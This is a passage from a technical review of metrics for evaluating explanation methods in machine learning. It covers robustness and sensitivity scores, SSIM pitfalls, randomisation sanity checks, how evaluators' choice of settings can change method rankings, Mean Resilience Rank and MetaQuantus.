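An explanation method can also use a neighbourhood, as SmoothGrad does when it averages the gradient over nearby inputs. If it averages evenly over everything within 0.2 of x, its largest change is 0.125 at radius 0.05 and 0.5 at radius 0.2, compared with 0 and 1 for the plain gradient. Smoothing therefore makes the explanation less robust at the smaller radius and more robust at the larger one. This is compatible with a proof by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing reduces sensitivity. Their upper limit is the average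 sensitivity across the smoothing window, which can exceed the sensitivity at x.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a related limit for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME. The ratio of explanation change to input change is at most:

L = G / (2σ)

G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise, so doubling the spread halves the limit. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. Infidelity is the mean squared error between the output changes the explanation predicts and the actual changes.

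### When the prediction changes too

A large perturbation can cross a decision boundary and change the predicted class, for example from "dog" to "wolf". A faithful explanation should then change too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar therefore discarded every pair of images with different predicted classes. They compared Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP), Grad-CAM and LIME on four networks and about 70,000 images.

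The share of pairs that survived this filter averaged 34.5% for random noise and 30.9% for a 15-degree rotation, but 1.0% or less for JPEG compression, brighter images and a 20-pixel shift. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because two of the three datasets did not match what the networks had learned, and the researchers did not fine-tune the networks. The averages are also inconsistent, since those for the five perturbations imply an overall rate of about 13% and those for the three datasets imply 35%. The case for filtering doesn't depend on the exact rates, but evaluators who filter should report how many pairs are left.

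An evaluator could set the filter to require only the same top class, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did, or also a similar confidence. Even then, it is debatable whether the explanation should stay the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, even if that makes the explanation unstable, while someone studying what the pictures show needs the evidence that the model uses consistently.

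The type of perturbation also affects robustness scores. On a combined score where 1 means no change, explanations averaged 0.497 after rotations and shifts, 0.557 after noise and brightness changes, and 0.576 after compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests using only noise overestimate robustness. Part of the gap may arise because they compared heatmaps position by position, which penalizes a heatmap that correctly rotates with the object. Rotating the heatmap back before comparing would distinguish a misplaced explanation from one that moved with the image.

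### Measuring the difference between two explanations

The combined score averages three measures, two of which rank Integrated Gradients and LIME in opposite orders. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps within small windows. Top-100 overlap is the number of entries that appear in both maps' top 100, divided by the number that appear in either. For both SSIM and top-100 overlap, higher values mean greater stability.

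| Dataset | SSIM, Integrated Gradients | SSIM, LIME | Overlap, Integrated Gradients | Overlap, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | **0.706** | 0.342 | 0.060 | **0.072** |
| CIFAR-10 | **0.799** | 0.363 | 0.121 | **0.131** |
| COCO | **0.703** | 0.333 | 0.051 | **0.065** |

Both measures are biased here. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution, and with about 100 segments per image, each segment covers roughly 1,500 of the 150,528 entries. The top 100 entries are therefore likely to be an arbitrary selection from one segment, so the overlap depends on how the software breaks ties.

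SSIM has a weakness that depends on normalisation. It multiplies a term for average brightness by this one:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stretch each map to run from 0 to 1 and set C to 0.0009. If two unrelated maps each have a variance of 0.04, the term is 0.0009 / 0.0809 = 0.01. If one extreme pixel has squeezed the other values together and the variance is only 0.0001, the term is 0.0009 / 0.0011 = 0.82. Unrelated maps can then look similar, which may be one reason why Integrated Gradients has a high SSIM while its top entries barely overlap.

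Normalisation also affects what a robustness score means by itself. In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested average and maximum sensitivity in two cases where they predicted the scores. In the first, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 artificial images of shapes on textured backgrounds and derived each explanation from the tree's path to its prediction. Both metrics scored 0.000, the perfect result they expected. They then replaced the explanations and predictions with random noise and expected a score of 1.0, but maximum sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They concluded that both metrics are unreliable.

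This conclusion seems too strong, because neither formula has a maximum of 1, so a low number need not mean high stability. Two independent noise maps, each with D values drawn from a standard normal distribution, typically differ by about √(2D). For a 128 by 128 map, that is 181, or 0.011 after dividing by the number of pixels. Such a division could have produced the result, although the paper does not state a normalisation, a radius or a number of samples. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the result to a neighbourhood limited to inputs with similar predictions, but their printed formulas limit the distance between inputs.

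The decision-tree result is also hard to interpret. A correct explanation of a tree should change when the input crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so a score of exactly zero may only mean that the perturbations were too small to cross one.

Yeh and colleagues rescaled every explanation to length 1, which makes such scores easier to interpret. Identical explanations then differ by 0, uncorrelated ones by about 1.41 and exact opposites by 2. On this scale, their score of 1.16 for input times gradient on ImageNet indicates large changes. But rescaling discards changes in overall size, and it fails when an explanation is zero everywhere, as both explanations of max(0, x) are for negative inputs.

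### Neighbourhoods in tabular data

In tabular data, a small change may produce an impossible row. Software often stores a category such as marital status as several columns of zeros and ones, so adding noise could turn "married" into 0.97 married and 0.02 divorced. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoided this on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, by using about 600 real test cases as the possible neighbours. However, there may be few real rows nearby. If categories are stored as zeros and ones, switching one category moves a row by √2, so a radius of 0.1 excludes every row with a different category.

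Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used noise between 0.01 and 0.05 and 20 neighbours per row. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets with logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based model, and grouped the results into ten bands by the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy. Whether LIME or Feature Ablation was more stable depended on whether they used average or maximum sensitivity. For rows that all the models classified correctly, Feature Ablation was more stable in five of the ten bands on average sensitivity, but LIME was more stable in all ten on maximum sensitivity. In the lowest band, Feature Ablation's average sensitivity was 0.067 and LIME's was 0.134 (lower is more stable), while their maximum sensitivities were 0.697 and 0.132.

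Tree models could produce this pattern, because their output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. Most small perturbations would leave Feature Ablation unchanged, while a few would change it a lot. The size of the difference is less certain, because LIME's maximum of 0.132 is below its average of 0.134, which is impossible if both scores use the same samples and scaling.

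Kernel SHAP had the highest average sensitivity in all ten bands, but part of that sensitivity may be random variation between runs, since each explanation used only 200 samples. Such variation affects the Lipschitz estimate more as the radius shrinks, because the sampling noise stays the same while the distance in the denominator approaches zero.

### Neighbourhoods inside LIME and faithfulness scores

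When LIME fits its linear model, it gives more weight to samples near the original input. A common weighting rule is:

w = exp(−d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. A sample at d = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.0001 when σ is 0.1, but 0.91 when σ is 1, so it counts almost fully at the larger width.

The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation itself. For max(0, x) at x = 0.1, a straight line fitted evenly to all inputs within 0.1 of that point has a slope of 1, which is the true gradient there. The slope falls to 0.84 for inputs within 0.2 and to 0.57 for inputs within 1, because the wider ranges include negative inputs, where changing x has no effect on the output. However, a very narrow kernel can leave too few samples with any real weight.

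Pereira and colleagues used a width of 0.1 and suspect that it contributed to LIME's erratic scores on the faithfulness estimate. For correctly classified rows, LIME had the lowest average faithfulness of the three methods in all ten bands, although it was the most stable by maximum sensitivity. They did not vary the width, so the cause remains uncertain.

Samplers that draw each feature independently can also give too much weight to unrealistic combinations. Suppose income and spending are scaled to follow normal distributions with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. They differ by more than 1 in about 2.5% of real rows. If a sampler keeps each feature's distribution but ignores the correlation, they differ by that much in 48% of its samples. The explanation may then mostly describe the model's behaviour on combinations that are rare in real data.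 Narrowing the kernel reduces this problem. Drawing features jointly addresses it more directly but requires a model of how they are related.

Perturbation size also affects which explanation looks faithful. If x falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the same small model, the output falls by 0.05, so an attribution of 1 per unit predicts the change exactly and has zero infidelity. If x falls by 0.3, the output falls by only 0.1, and the best attribution is 0.33 per unit. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the gradient minimises infidelity when single-feature changes become very small. Setting one feature at a time to zero favours Occlusion, while removing features in the combinations SHAP uses favours Shapley values, so two evaluators who both report infidelity could still favour different explanations.

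The number of samples also affects faithfulness scores. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* repeated the sensitivity-n metric 100 times on the same 256 images. Random variation between runs was a much larger problem for this metric than for a version that removed whole segments, especially on three datasets of larger photographs.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

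Randomisation tests alter the model instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised a network's layers from the output backwards and suggested discarding methods whose maps stayed similar.

Critics objected that the result depends on how the comparison is made. Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients failed when the test used absolute attributions but passed when it kept their signs. Yeh and colleagues measured a similar effect by randomising the last layer of a ResNet-50 and calculating rank correlations, where lower is better.

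| Explanation | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | **0.10** | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 0.13 | **0.28** |

The smoothed gradient ranks best when attributions keep their signs and ties for worst when they are replaced by their absolute values. Absolute values are reasonable if the user only wants to know which parts of the input influenced the model, but they don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

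*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised a broader objection to the randomisation test by comparing it with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. The occlusion test replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient on the randomisation test but clearly better on the occlusion test.

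They traced part of the gap to SSIM, which gives random noise an advantage, as correlation does. Noise has no covariance with another map, so the SSIM term shown earlier is close to zero. Binder and colleagues proved that rescaling the maps does not remove this advantage. A noisy method can therefore outrank a cleaner one without depending more on the model.

The order of the layers also limits how much a faithful explanation can change. Randomising the later layers of a network leaves the early ones unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful explanation should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential. In Binder and colleagues' analysis of a single neuron, if one group of inputs is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give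 the less active group the larger positive total at most about 6% of the time.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's output scores still correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps hardly changed. The similar maps were correct, because the network still computed much the same function. Randomising from the input onwards would destroy the early features first, which Binder and colleagues suggest might be more informative.

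Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, and mainly dispute how the score should be used. They recommend using the test to check whether randomising the weights has any effect on the explanation, but not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, although the occlusion test they use for comparison depends on its own masking rule.

Hedström and other colleagues later proposed two revised tests. The first averages explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods, but the evaluator must choose a noise level and a number of samples. The second randomises the whole model at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. The evaluator no longer has to choose a layer order or a similarity measure, but must choose a measure of complexity. In Klotz and colleagues' experiments,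 random noise had no advantage on the second test, probably because a map that is already random can hardly become more complex.

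## Can an evaluator get the winner it wants by choosing settings?

An evaluator can make any of several explanation methods come first on some datasets, but on others the same method keeps winning. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested this by searching for settings that favoured a chosen method. Their opening example uses a deletion score, where lower is better, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they replaced removed pixels with uniform noise, Saliency (the plain gradient) came first with 20.23, ahead of Kernel SHAP with 23.94 and LRP with 25.19. When they used blur instead, LRP came first with 19.31, ahead of Saliency with 22.96 and Kernel SHAP with 24.87. Both masking rules are common, so a reader who saw only one result would have little reason to question it.

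### Two ways to search

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose faithfulness metrics because these have at least three settings, whereas localisation metrics usually have one or none. They took common values from the literature to build a feasible set of 18 configurations:

- 14, 28 or 56 pixels removed per step (112, 224 or 448 on ImageNet)
- Gaussian noise, uniform noise or Gaussian blur as the masking rule
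- normalisation of the attributions on or off

The first search, intra-manipulation, finds the configuration that gives one method its best score:

maximise F(eₘ; a) over all a in A

The second, inter-manipulation, favours one method over its rivals:

maximise F(eₘ; a) − Σ F(eₘ′; a) over all a in A

F is the metric, eₘ is the favoured method's explanation, and the sum runs over the rival explanations eₘ′. A is the set of feasible configurations, and a is one of them. Both formulas assume that higher scores are better, so the signs flip for deletion, where lower scores are better.

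The first search cut LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86, but much of this drop probably comes from doubling the step size from 28 pixels to 56. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this change halves the number of steps from 28 to 14. The published scores seem to be sums of the model's confidence over the steps rather than averages, so halving the number of steps would roughly halve the score. Averaged over the steps, LRP's score would have fallen from about 0.90 to 0.56, a drop of 38% instead of 69%.

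### Which methods could win

The second search is the more serious test because it compares all the methods under the same configuration. Each cell in the table gives the scores of LRP, Saliency and Kernel SHAP, in that order, with the best in bold. The starting configuration used uniform noise, the middle step size and no normalisation.

| Search | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet |
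|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25.19 / **20.23** / 23.94 | 21.46 / **15.65** / 21.45 | **21.31** / 23.28 / 22.06 | 129.61 / **124.93** / 128.72 |
| Favour LRP | **37.79** / 46.23 / 50.77 | 35.42 / **34.75** / 41.42 | **43.53** / 47.42 / 45.30 | 128.02 / **123.93** / 131.97 |
| Favour Saliency | 51.41 / **41.57** / 49.25 | 43.80 / **31.83** / 37.36 | 25.86 / **19.61** / 19.99 | 167.14 / **147.56** / 167.74 |
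| Favour Kernel SHAP | 12.07 / **9.72** / 11.53 | 43.80 / **31.83** / 37.36 | 26.42 / 19.95 / **19.55** | 74.93 / **74.21** / 74.66 |

On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, the search could make any of the three methods win. LRP's drop from first to a distant last is convincing. The other two methods are much closer, about 2% apart in both of the last rows, and the paper gives no margin of error for these scores. On MNIST, either LRP or Saliency could win. On FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and ImageNet, Saliency had the lowest score in every configuration in the table.

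The printed formula subtracts the rivals' total score, which does not quite match these results. For five of the twelve searches, another configuration in the table does better by that measure than the one the search chose. Subtracting the rivals' average fits all twelve. If the search did use the average, the ImageNet result is stronger than it looks, because neither LRP nor Kernel SHAP could have come first in any of the 18 configurations. A method in first place must beat its rivals' average, and even in the configurations that most favoured them, these two scored slightly worse than that average, by 0.07 and 0.09.

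### When a conclusion is safe

A large lead under one configuration does not reliably predict whether the winner will change under another. In the starting configuration on MNIST, Saliency led with a score 15% below the runner-up's, but it lost the lead under blur. On ImageNet, its score was only 3% below the runner-up's, and it stayed ahead.

Changing a setting can reverse the ranking of methods only if it affects their scores differently. Switching from noise to blur on MNIST lowered LRP's score by 23% and raised Saliency's by 13%. On ImageNet, scores ranged from about 74 to 168, but those of the three methods mostly rose and fell together. An evaluator can find out whether a setting affects the methods differently only by running the other configurations.

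Even then, the conclusion is safe only within the feasible set, which here included no constant colours or generated fills and always removed the most important pixels first. The ImageNet scores also came from only 100 images, and Saliency's smallest lead was 0.45. A stable lead also doesn't prove that Saliency is the most faithful method. All 18 configurations removed the highest-ranked pixels wherever they lay, and Wang and Wang had found that scattered holes disrupt a network more than compact ones. This favours Saliency, which uses the plain gradient.

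Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report another stable ranking in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce explanations and compared it with two older methods on a ConvNeXt image classifier. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Masking rule | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | **0.429** | 0.266 | 0.138 |
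| Zeros | **0.466** | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | **0.261** | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM leads partly because Møller and colleagues trained it to do well on these curves, using the same three kinds of masking. The stable order of RISE and Integrated Gradients is more informative, since neither method had that advantage. The choice of classifier mattered more here. On another network, VGG16, RISE came first and Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind.

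### Mean Resilience Rank

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every configuration in the feasible set and averaging the ranks:

MRRₘ = (1/|A|) Σₐ Rₘ(a) / M

|A| is the number of configurations, M is the number of methods, and Rₘ(a) is method m's rank under configuration a, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. For deletion, a lower Mean Resilience Rank (MRR) is better. The starting configuration on MNIST gives ranks of 2 for LRP, 0 for Saliency and 1 for Kernel SHAP, which contribute 0.67, 0 and 0.33 to their averages. With three methods the worst possible MRR is therefore 0.67, although the paper gives it as 1.

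The next table shows the published results, with the standard deviation after each average.

| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.37 ± 0.33 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.31 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.37 ± 0.31 | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.33 | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| All four | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.41 ± 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |

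Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that LRP performs best overall, closely followed by Kernel SHAP, and that Saliency is consistently worse.

### The published ranks do not match the scores

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the deletion scores. On ImageNet, Saliency has the best score in every configuration the paper prints, yet it has the worst MRR. On FashionMNIST, LRP's average of 0.33 with no variation means it came second in all 18 configurations, but it came last in the configuration that most favoured Saliency.

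The paper does not explain the mismatch. One possible cause is that sorting functions often return a list of methods in order of score, and programmers commonly mistake it for a list of each method's rank. If LRP is method 0, Saliency is 1 and Kernel SHAP is 2, the starting scores on MNIST put Saliency first, Kernel SHAP second and LRP third, which produces the list 1, 2, 0. Reading that list as ranks would give LRP a 1, Saliency a 2 and Kernel SHAP a 0, so Saliency, the winner, would appear to have come last.

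This slip reproduces the MNIST and FashionMNIST averages exactly, and their standard deviations to within 0.01. It also fits the deletion scores, since it implies that LRP won on MNIST in six configurations, the number that use blur. Undoing it changes the ranking considerably:

| Method | MNIST, published | MNIST, corrected | FashionMNIST, published | FashionMNIST, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
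| LRP | **0.22** | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | **0.11** | 0.44 | **0** |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.37 | 0.52 | **0.22** | 0.44 |

Saliency would then be the best method on both datasets. This correction is inferred from the published numbers, and it does not account for the other two datasets. Each configuration contributes 0, 0.33 or 0.67 to a method's average, so LRP's average of 0.26 on ImageNet cannot have a standard deviation of zero. The three averages for a dataset should also total 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST total 0.91. The published MRR table is therefore weak evidence about which method is best, though the errors do not affect the deletion scores or the case for averaging ranks.

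### Are there really 18 configurations?

Normalisation may not matter in this test. The paper's example of normalisation is standardising, which subtracts the mean attribution and divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the attributions in the same order, so the deletion score doesn't change, apart from any random noise in the fill.

Standardising could change the score if the evaluator took absolute values afterwards. Attributions of 1, 3 and 8 have a mean of 4. Subtracting it gives −3, −1 and 4, so the first feature now outranks the second in absolute value. If the evaluator does not take absolute values after standardising, the 18 configurations are nine pairs of near-duplicates. Counting both members of each pair does not change an average rank, but it makes the evidence look more varied than it is.

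### Can an evaluator manipulate the average?

Wickstrøm and colleagues write on a conference poster that ranking "removes the possibility for manipulation", and more cautiously in their paper that it leaves little room for manipulation. Even the cautious claim is too strong if the evaluator can choose the feasible set. Suppose, as in the opening MNIST example, that the ranking is Saliency, Kernel SHAP, LRP under every noise configuration and LRP, Saliency, Kernel SHAP under every blur configuration. An evaluator could favor LRP by adding several blur strengths, or Saliency by adding several kinds of noise, and each addition would be defensible by itself.

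| Feasible set | Methods compared | MRR, LRP | MRR, Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 noise, 1 blur | All three | 0.44 | **0.11** |
| 1 noise, 3 blur | All three | **0.17** | 0.25 |
| 2 noise, 3 blur | All three | 0.27 | **0.20** |
| 2 noise, 3 blur | LRP and Saliency | **0.20** | 0.30 |

The last two rows use the same configurations, but dropping Kernel SHAP changes the winner. LRP ranked below both other methods under noise, so removing one of them improves its rank there.

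Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen feasible set could make manipulation easier by adding more settings to choose from, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Choosing the set takes knowledge of the data and the model. For example, replacing pixels with zeros may suit natural photographs but could leave the prediction unchanged on images with a black background. The amount of computation also rises quickly as evaluators add methods and settings, and averaging over datasets can hide a result that matters for one of them.

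*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) raises a similar concern about averages. It studies models that select panels of genes for follow-up experiments, and finds that the reported panel depends on which range of settings the researcher searched. Averaging over the range did not remove this dependence and usually produced a panel that none of the fitted models had selected.

### Selection without intent

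An evaluator can get the same result without deliberately searching for favorable settings. Suppose a researcher tests a new method with noise and it loses. They notice, correctly, that noise makes the images unrealistic, so they switch to blur. The new method wins and they publish. Each step is reasonable, but they would probably not have questioned the noise if their method had won the first time.

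Even a few configurations can be enough for a method to come first by chance. If three methods were equally good and each configuration ranked them at random, a given method would have a 70% chance of coming first in at least one of three configurations, and a 97% chance in at least one of nine. Rankings from real configurations tend to be more alike than random ones, so the true chances are lower.

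In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) compared 13 methods for predicting patient survival on 18 cancer datasets. They varied which datasets to include, how to measure performance, how to fill in missing results and how to combine the datasets, and the methods' rankings changed widely. They believe that very few researchers intend to cheat, but that anyone can fool themselves, including researchers whose comparisons are meant to be neutral. Changing a performance measure after seeing the results can be legitimate if the researcher explains why. It becomes a problem when the reason is that the first result was disappointing, and readers usually cannot tell when researchers made their choices.

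An analyst can also get a desired explanation by choosing which model to explain, before anyone scores the explanation. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) searched among models of similar accuracy for one whose SHAP values supported a conclusion chosen in advance. For features that could be manipulated this way, a guided search was on average three times as fast as random sampling. Datasets were more vulnerable when their features carried overlapping information, presumably because different models could then rely on different features without losing accuracy. Fixing the metric's settings in advance would not prevent this, since the analyst is choosing the model.

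### Later responses

Other researchers have responded to the warning, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the manipulation experiments. In their position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) cite the study in calling for standard metrics that are harder to manipulate, but they do not test the claim. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) addresses the same sensitivity to settings by comparing an explanation with its inverse instead of averaging ranks over many settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed extending their analysis to robustness and randomisation metrics, and building an open database of benchmark results so that others would not have to repeat every run.

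## How can an evaluator tell whether a metric works?

An evaluator can show that a metric fails, but can rarely prove that it works, because that would require correct explanations to check its scores against. Tests for failure can still rule out bad configurations before the evaluator compares explanation methods. To run such a test, the evaluator can score a deliberately useless explanation, disturb the input or the model, or build a task with a known answer.

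### Control explanations

A control explanation tests a metric only if the evaluator decides in advance how a working metric should score it. The right score depends on the property the metric measures. Random noise should score badly on faithfulness, but a map that is the same for every input should get a perfect robustness score. Rejecting every metric that gives some control a good score would therefore discard robustness metrics that work.

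A single random map is a weak test because it may happen to highlight the right pixels. Using many images, with a new random map for each, is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites a study by Chan and colleagues that compares metrics by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones. A metric that returned random numbers would score the real explanation above the random map on about half the images. With 100 images, it would do so on 60 or more only about 3% of the time.

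This is a low bar. Both faithfulness metrics in Klotz and colleagues' satellite experiments cleared it, yet they usually disagreed about the best method.

### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

MetaQuantus, the procedure that Hedström and colleagues developed, disturbs the input or the model and measures how a metric's scores respond. It works as follows:

1. Explain N test images with L explanation methods, and score every explanation with the metric.
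2. Make a minor change that leaves the predicted class the same, then explain and score the images again. The change can be noise of at most 0.001 on each pixel, or multiplying each of the model's weights by a random number very close to 1.
3. Make a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, using much larger noise, and again explain the original class and score the result.
4. Repeat each change K times and compare the scores before and after.

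Intra-consistency (IAC) measures whether the scores stay similar after a minor change and shift after a disruptive one, as a reliable metric's should:

IAC = (1/K) Σₖ p(q, q′ₖ)

Here q is the list of original scores, q′ₖ is the list after the k-th change, and p is the p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference in score for each image, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether increases and decreases balance out. A low p-value means the scores have shifted. A shift is desirable after a disruptive change, so Hedström and colleagues use 1 − IAC in that case.

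Inter-consistency (IEC) compares explanation methods:

IEC = (1/NL) Σᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ

After a minor change, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if method j keeps its rank on image i, and 0 otherwise. If three methods score 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 before the change and 0.80, 0.79 and 0.66 after it, only the third keeps its rank, so the image contributes 1/3. After a disruptive change, Uᵢⱼ is 1 if the method's score gets worse.

The meta-consistency score (MC) is the plain average of these four numbers, and its best possible value is 1. The table gives MC for ten metrics, averaged over changes to the input and the model. The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-18, 206 images and three explanation methods, while the MNIST experiment used a small network, 1,024 images and six methods.

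| Family | Metric | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Sparseness | **0.636** | **0.558** |
| Complexity | Entropy complexity | 0.562 | 0.521 |
| Faithfulness | Pixel flipping | **0.698** | **0.626** |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.540 |
| Localisation | Relevance mass accuracy | **0.580** | 0.552 |
| Localisation | Pointing game | 0.537 | **0.586** |
| Randomisation | Model parameter randomisation test | **0.697** | 0.583 |
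| Randomisation | Random logit test | 0.604 | **0.666** |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz estimate | **0.615** | **0.741** |
| Robustness | Max-sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.649 |

No metric scores close to 1. The same metric scores better on both datasets in the complexity, faithfulness and robustness families, but not in the localisation or randomisation families. Some gaps are too small to matter. For example, the two robustness metrics differ by 0.005 on ImageNet, where their standard deviations are about 0.07. Hedström and colleagues also tested localisation and complexity metrics on two transformer networks and found much the same strengths and weaknesses as on the ResNet-18.

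### What counts as a good reliability score?

To check their procedure, Hedström and colleagues built a metric that returns the same scores whatever the input, model or explanation. It passes both parts of the test for minor changes and fails both parts for disruptive ones, so its overall score is 0.5, which gives a reference point for reading other scores. Faithfulness correlation scored lower than this on ImageNet, at 0.480.

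Under these formulas, a metric that returned new random numbers each time would have p-values averaging 0.5, and each of three methods would keep its rank a third of the time. Even an excellent metric can realistically reach only about 0.88, not 1, because the p-values also average about 0.5 when a minor change moves scores up and down purely by chance. In the ImageNet results, 15 of the 20 values for this part of the score lie between 0.45 and 0.60.

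The next table compares these reference points with two real metrics on ImageNet, using the results for changes to the model's weights.

| Metric | Scores stable after minor change | Ranks stable after minor change | Scores shift after disruption | Scores worsen after disruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic best case | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Same scores every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
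| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

In this configuration, faithfulness correlation appears to give almost random scores on ImageNet, which is a good reason to exclude it from a comparison on that dataset. It does better on MNIST, where its scores change clearly after disruption, but methods still keep their ranks only 19% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

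The four parts are more informative than their average. The pointing game checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside the marked region. On MNIST, it has exactly the same four values as the constant metric when the model's weights change. Hedström and colleagues attribute the weak response of localisation metrics to the size of the marked regions.

A low value for one part of a metric's reliability score can also be misleading. After small changes to MNIST images, entropy complexity never changed its ranking of the methods, but its score stability was only 0.009. A tiny score shift in the same direction on most images would produce this result, because a Wilcoxon test on 1,024 images can detect very small shifts. A larger test set could therefore lower the reliability score without the metric behaving any worse.

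It is also questionable whether scores should worsen after disruption. In the earlier three-feature model, the exact map is just as correct after the weights change, so its faithfulness correlation stays at 1. MetaQuantus would count this unchanged score against the metric. Robustness metrics have the same problem, since a ruined model can still have stable explanations. When Hedström and colleagues disrupted the weights of the ImageNet model, max-sensitivity worsened in only 2% of cases.

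Hedström and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their test assumes that explanations of the undisturbed model score about as well as the explanation methods allow. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, so they do not expect this part of the score to reach 1.

### Choosing settings by their reliability

MetaQuantus can also compare configurations of one metric. Hedström and colleagues tried 12 configurations of faithfulness correlation on ImageNet, combining three masking rules (black, uniform noise and the mean) with subsets of 28, 52, 102 or 128 features. Mean masking with 102 features scored highest, so they recommend it, but the 12 scores were similar. They contrast this similarity with earlier studies in which settings changed the results of faithfulness metrics considerably.

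The two findings are compatible, because meta-consistency does not depend on which explanation method ranks first. Two configurations could consistently rank LIME and Grad-CAM in opposite orders and still have the same reliability score. Similar scores may also mean that all 12 configurations are about equally unreliable, since this metric's score was close to that of random numbers in the main ImageNet experiment.

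The same difficulty affects Hedström and colleagues' test of whether metrics in one family measure the same thing. They correlated the metrics' four-part reliability profiles instead of their rankings of explanation methods, but two metrics can have similar reliability profiles without measuring the same thing. On every dataset, profiles were more alike within families than between them, although the correlations varied widely. They suggest that earlier studies found less agreement because they considered only one criterion, such as ranking consistency.

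MetaQuantus has its own settings, including the noise levels, the number of repetitions and the set of explanation methods. Hedström and colleagues tried sets of two to four methods and found that the choice had little effect on the overall scores. It can matter more for the individual parts of those scores. With pixel flipping, methods kept their ranks about 71% of the time on ImageNet, where three methods were compared and the chance level was 33%. On MNIST, with six methods and a chance level of 17%, they kept their ranks 30% of the time. The raw percentages therefore exaggerate the difference between the datasets.

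### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

A reliable score can still be hard to interpret because some predictions are easier to explain than others. In the three-feature example, the exact map's pixel-flipping area was 3.17, the best possible for that input. But if an input's three features each contribute 2.11 to the output, every explanation gets 3.17 because the order of removal makes no difference.

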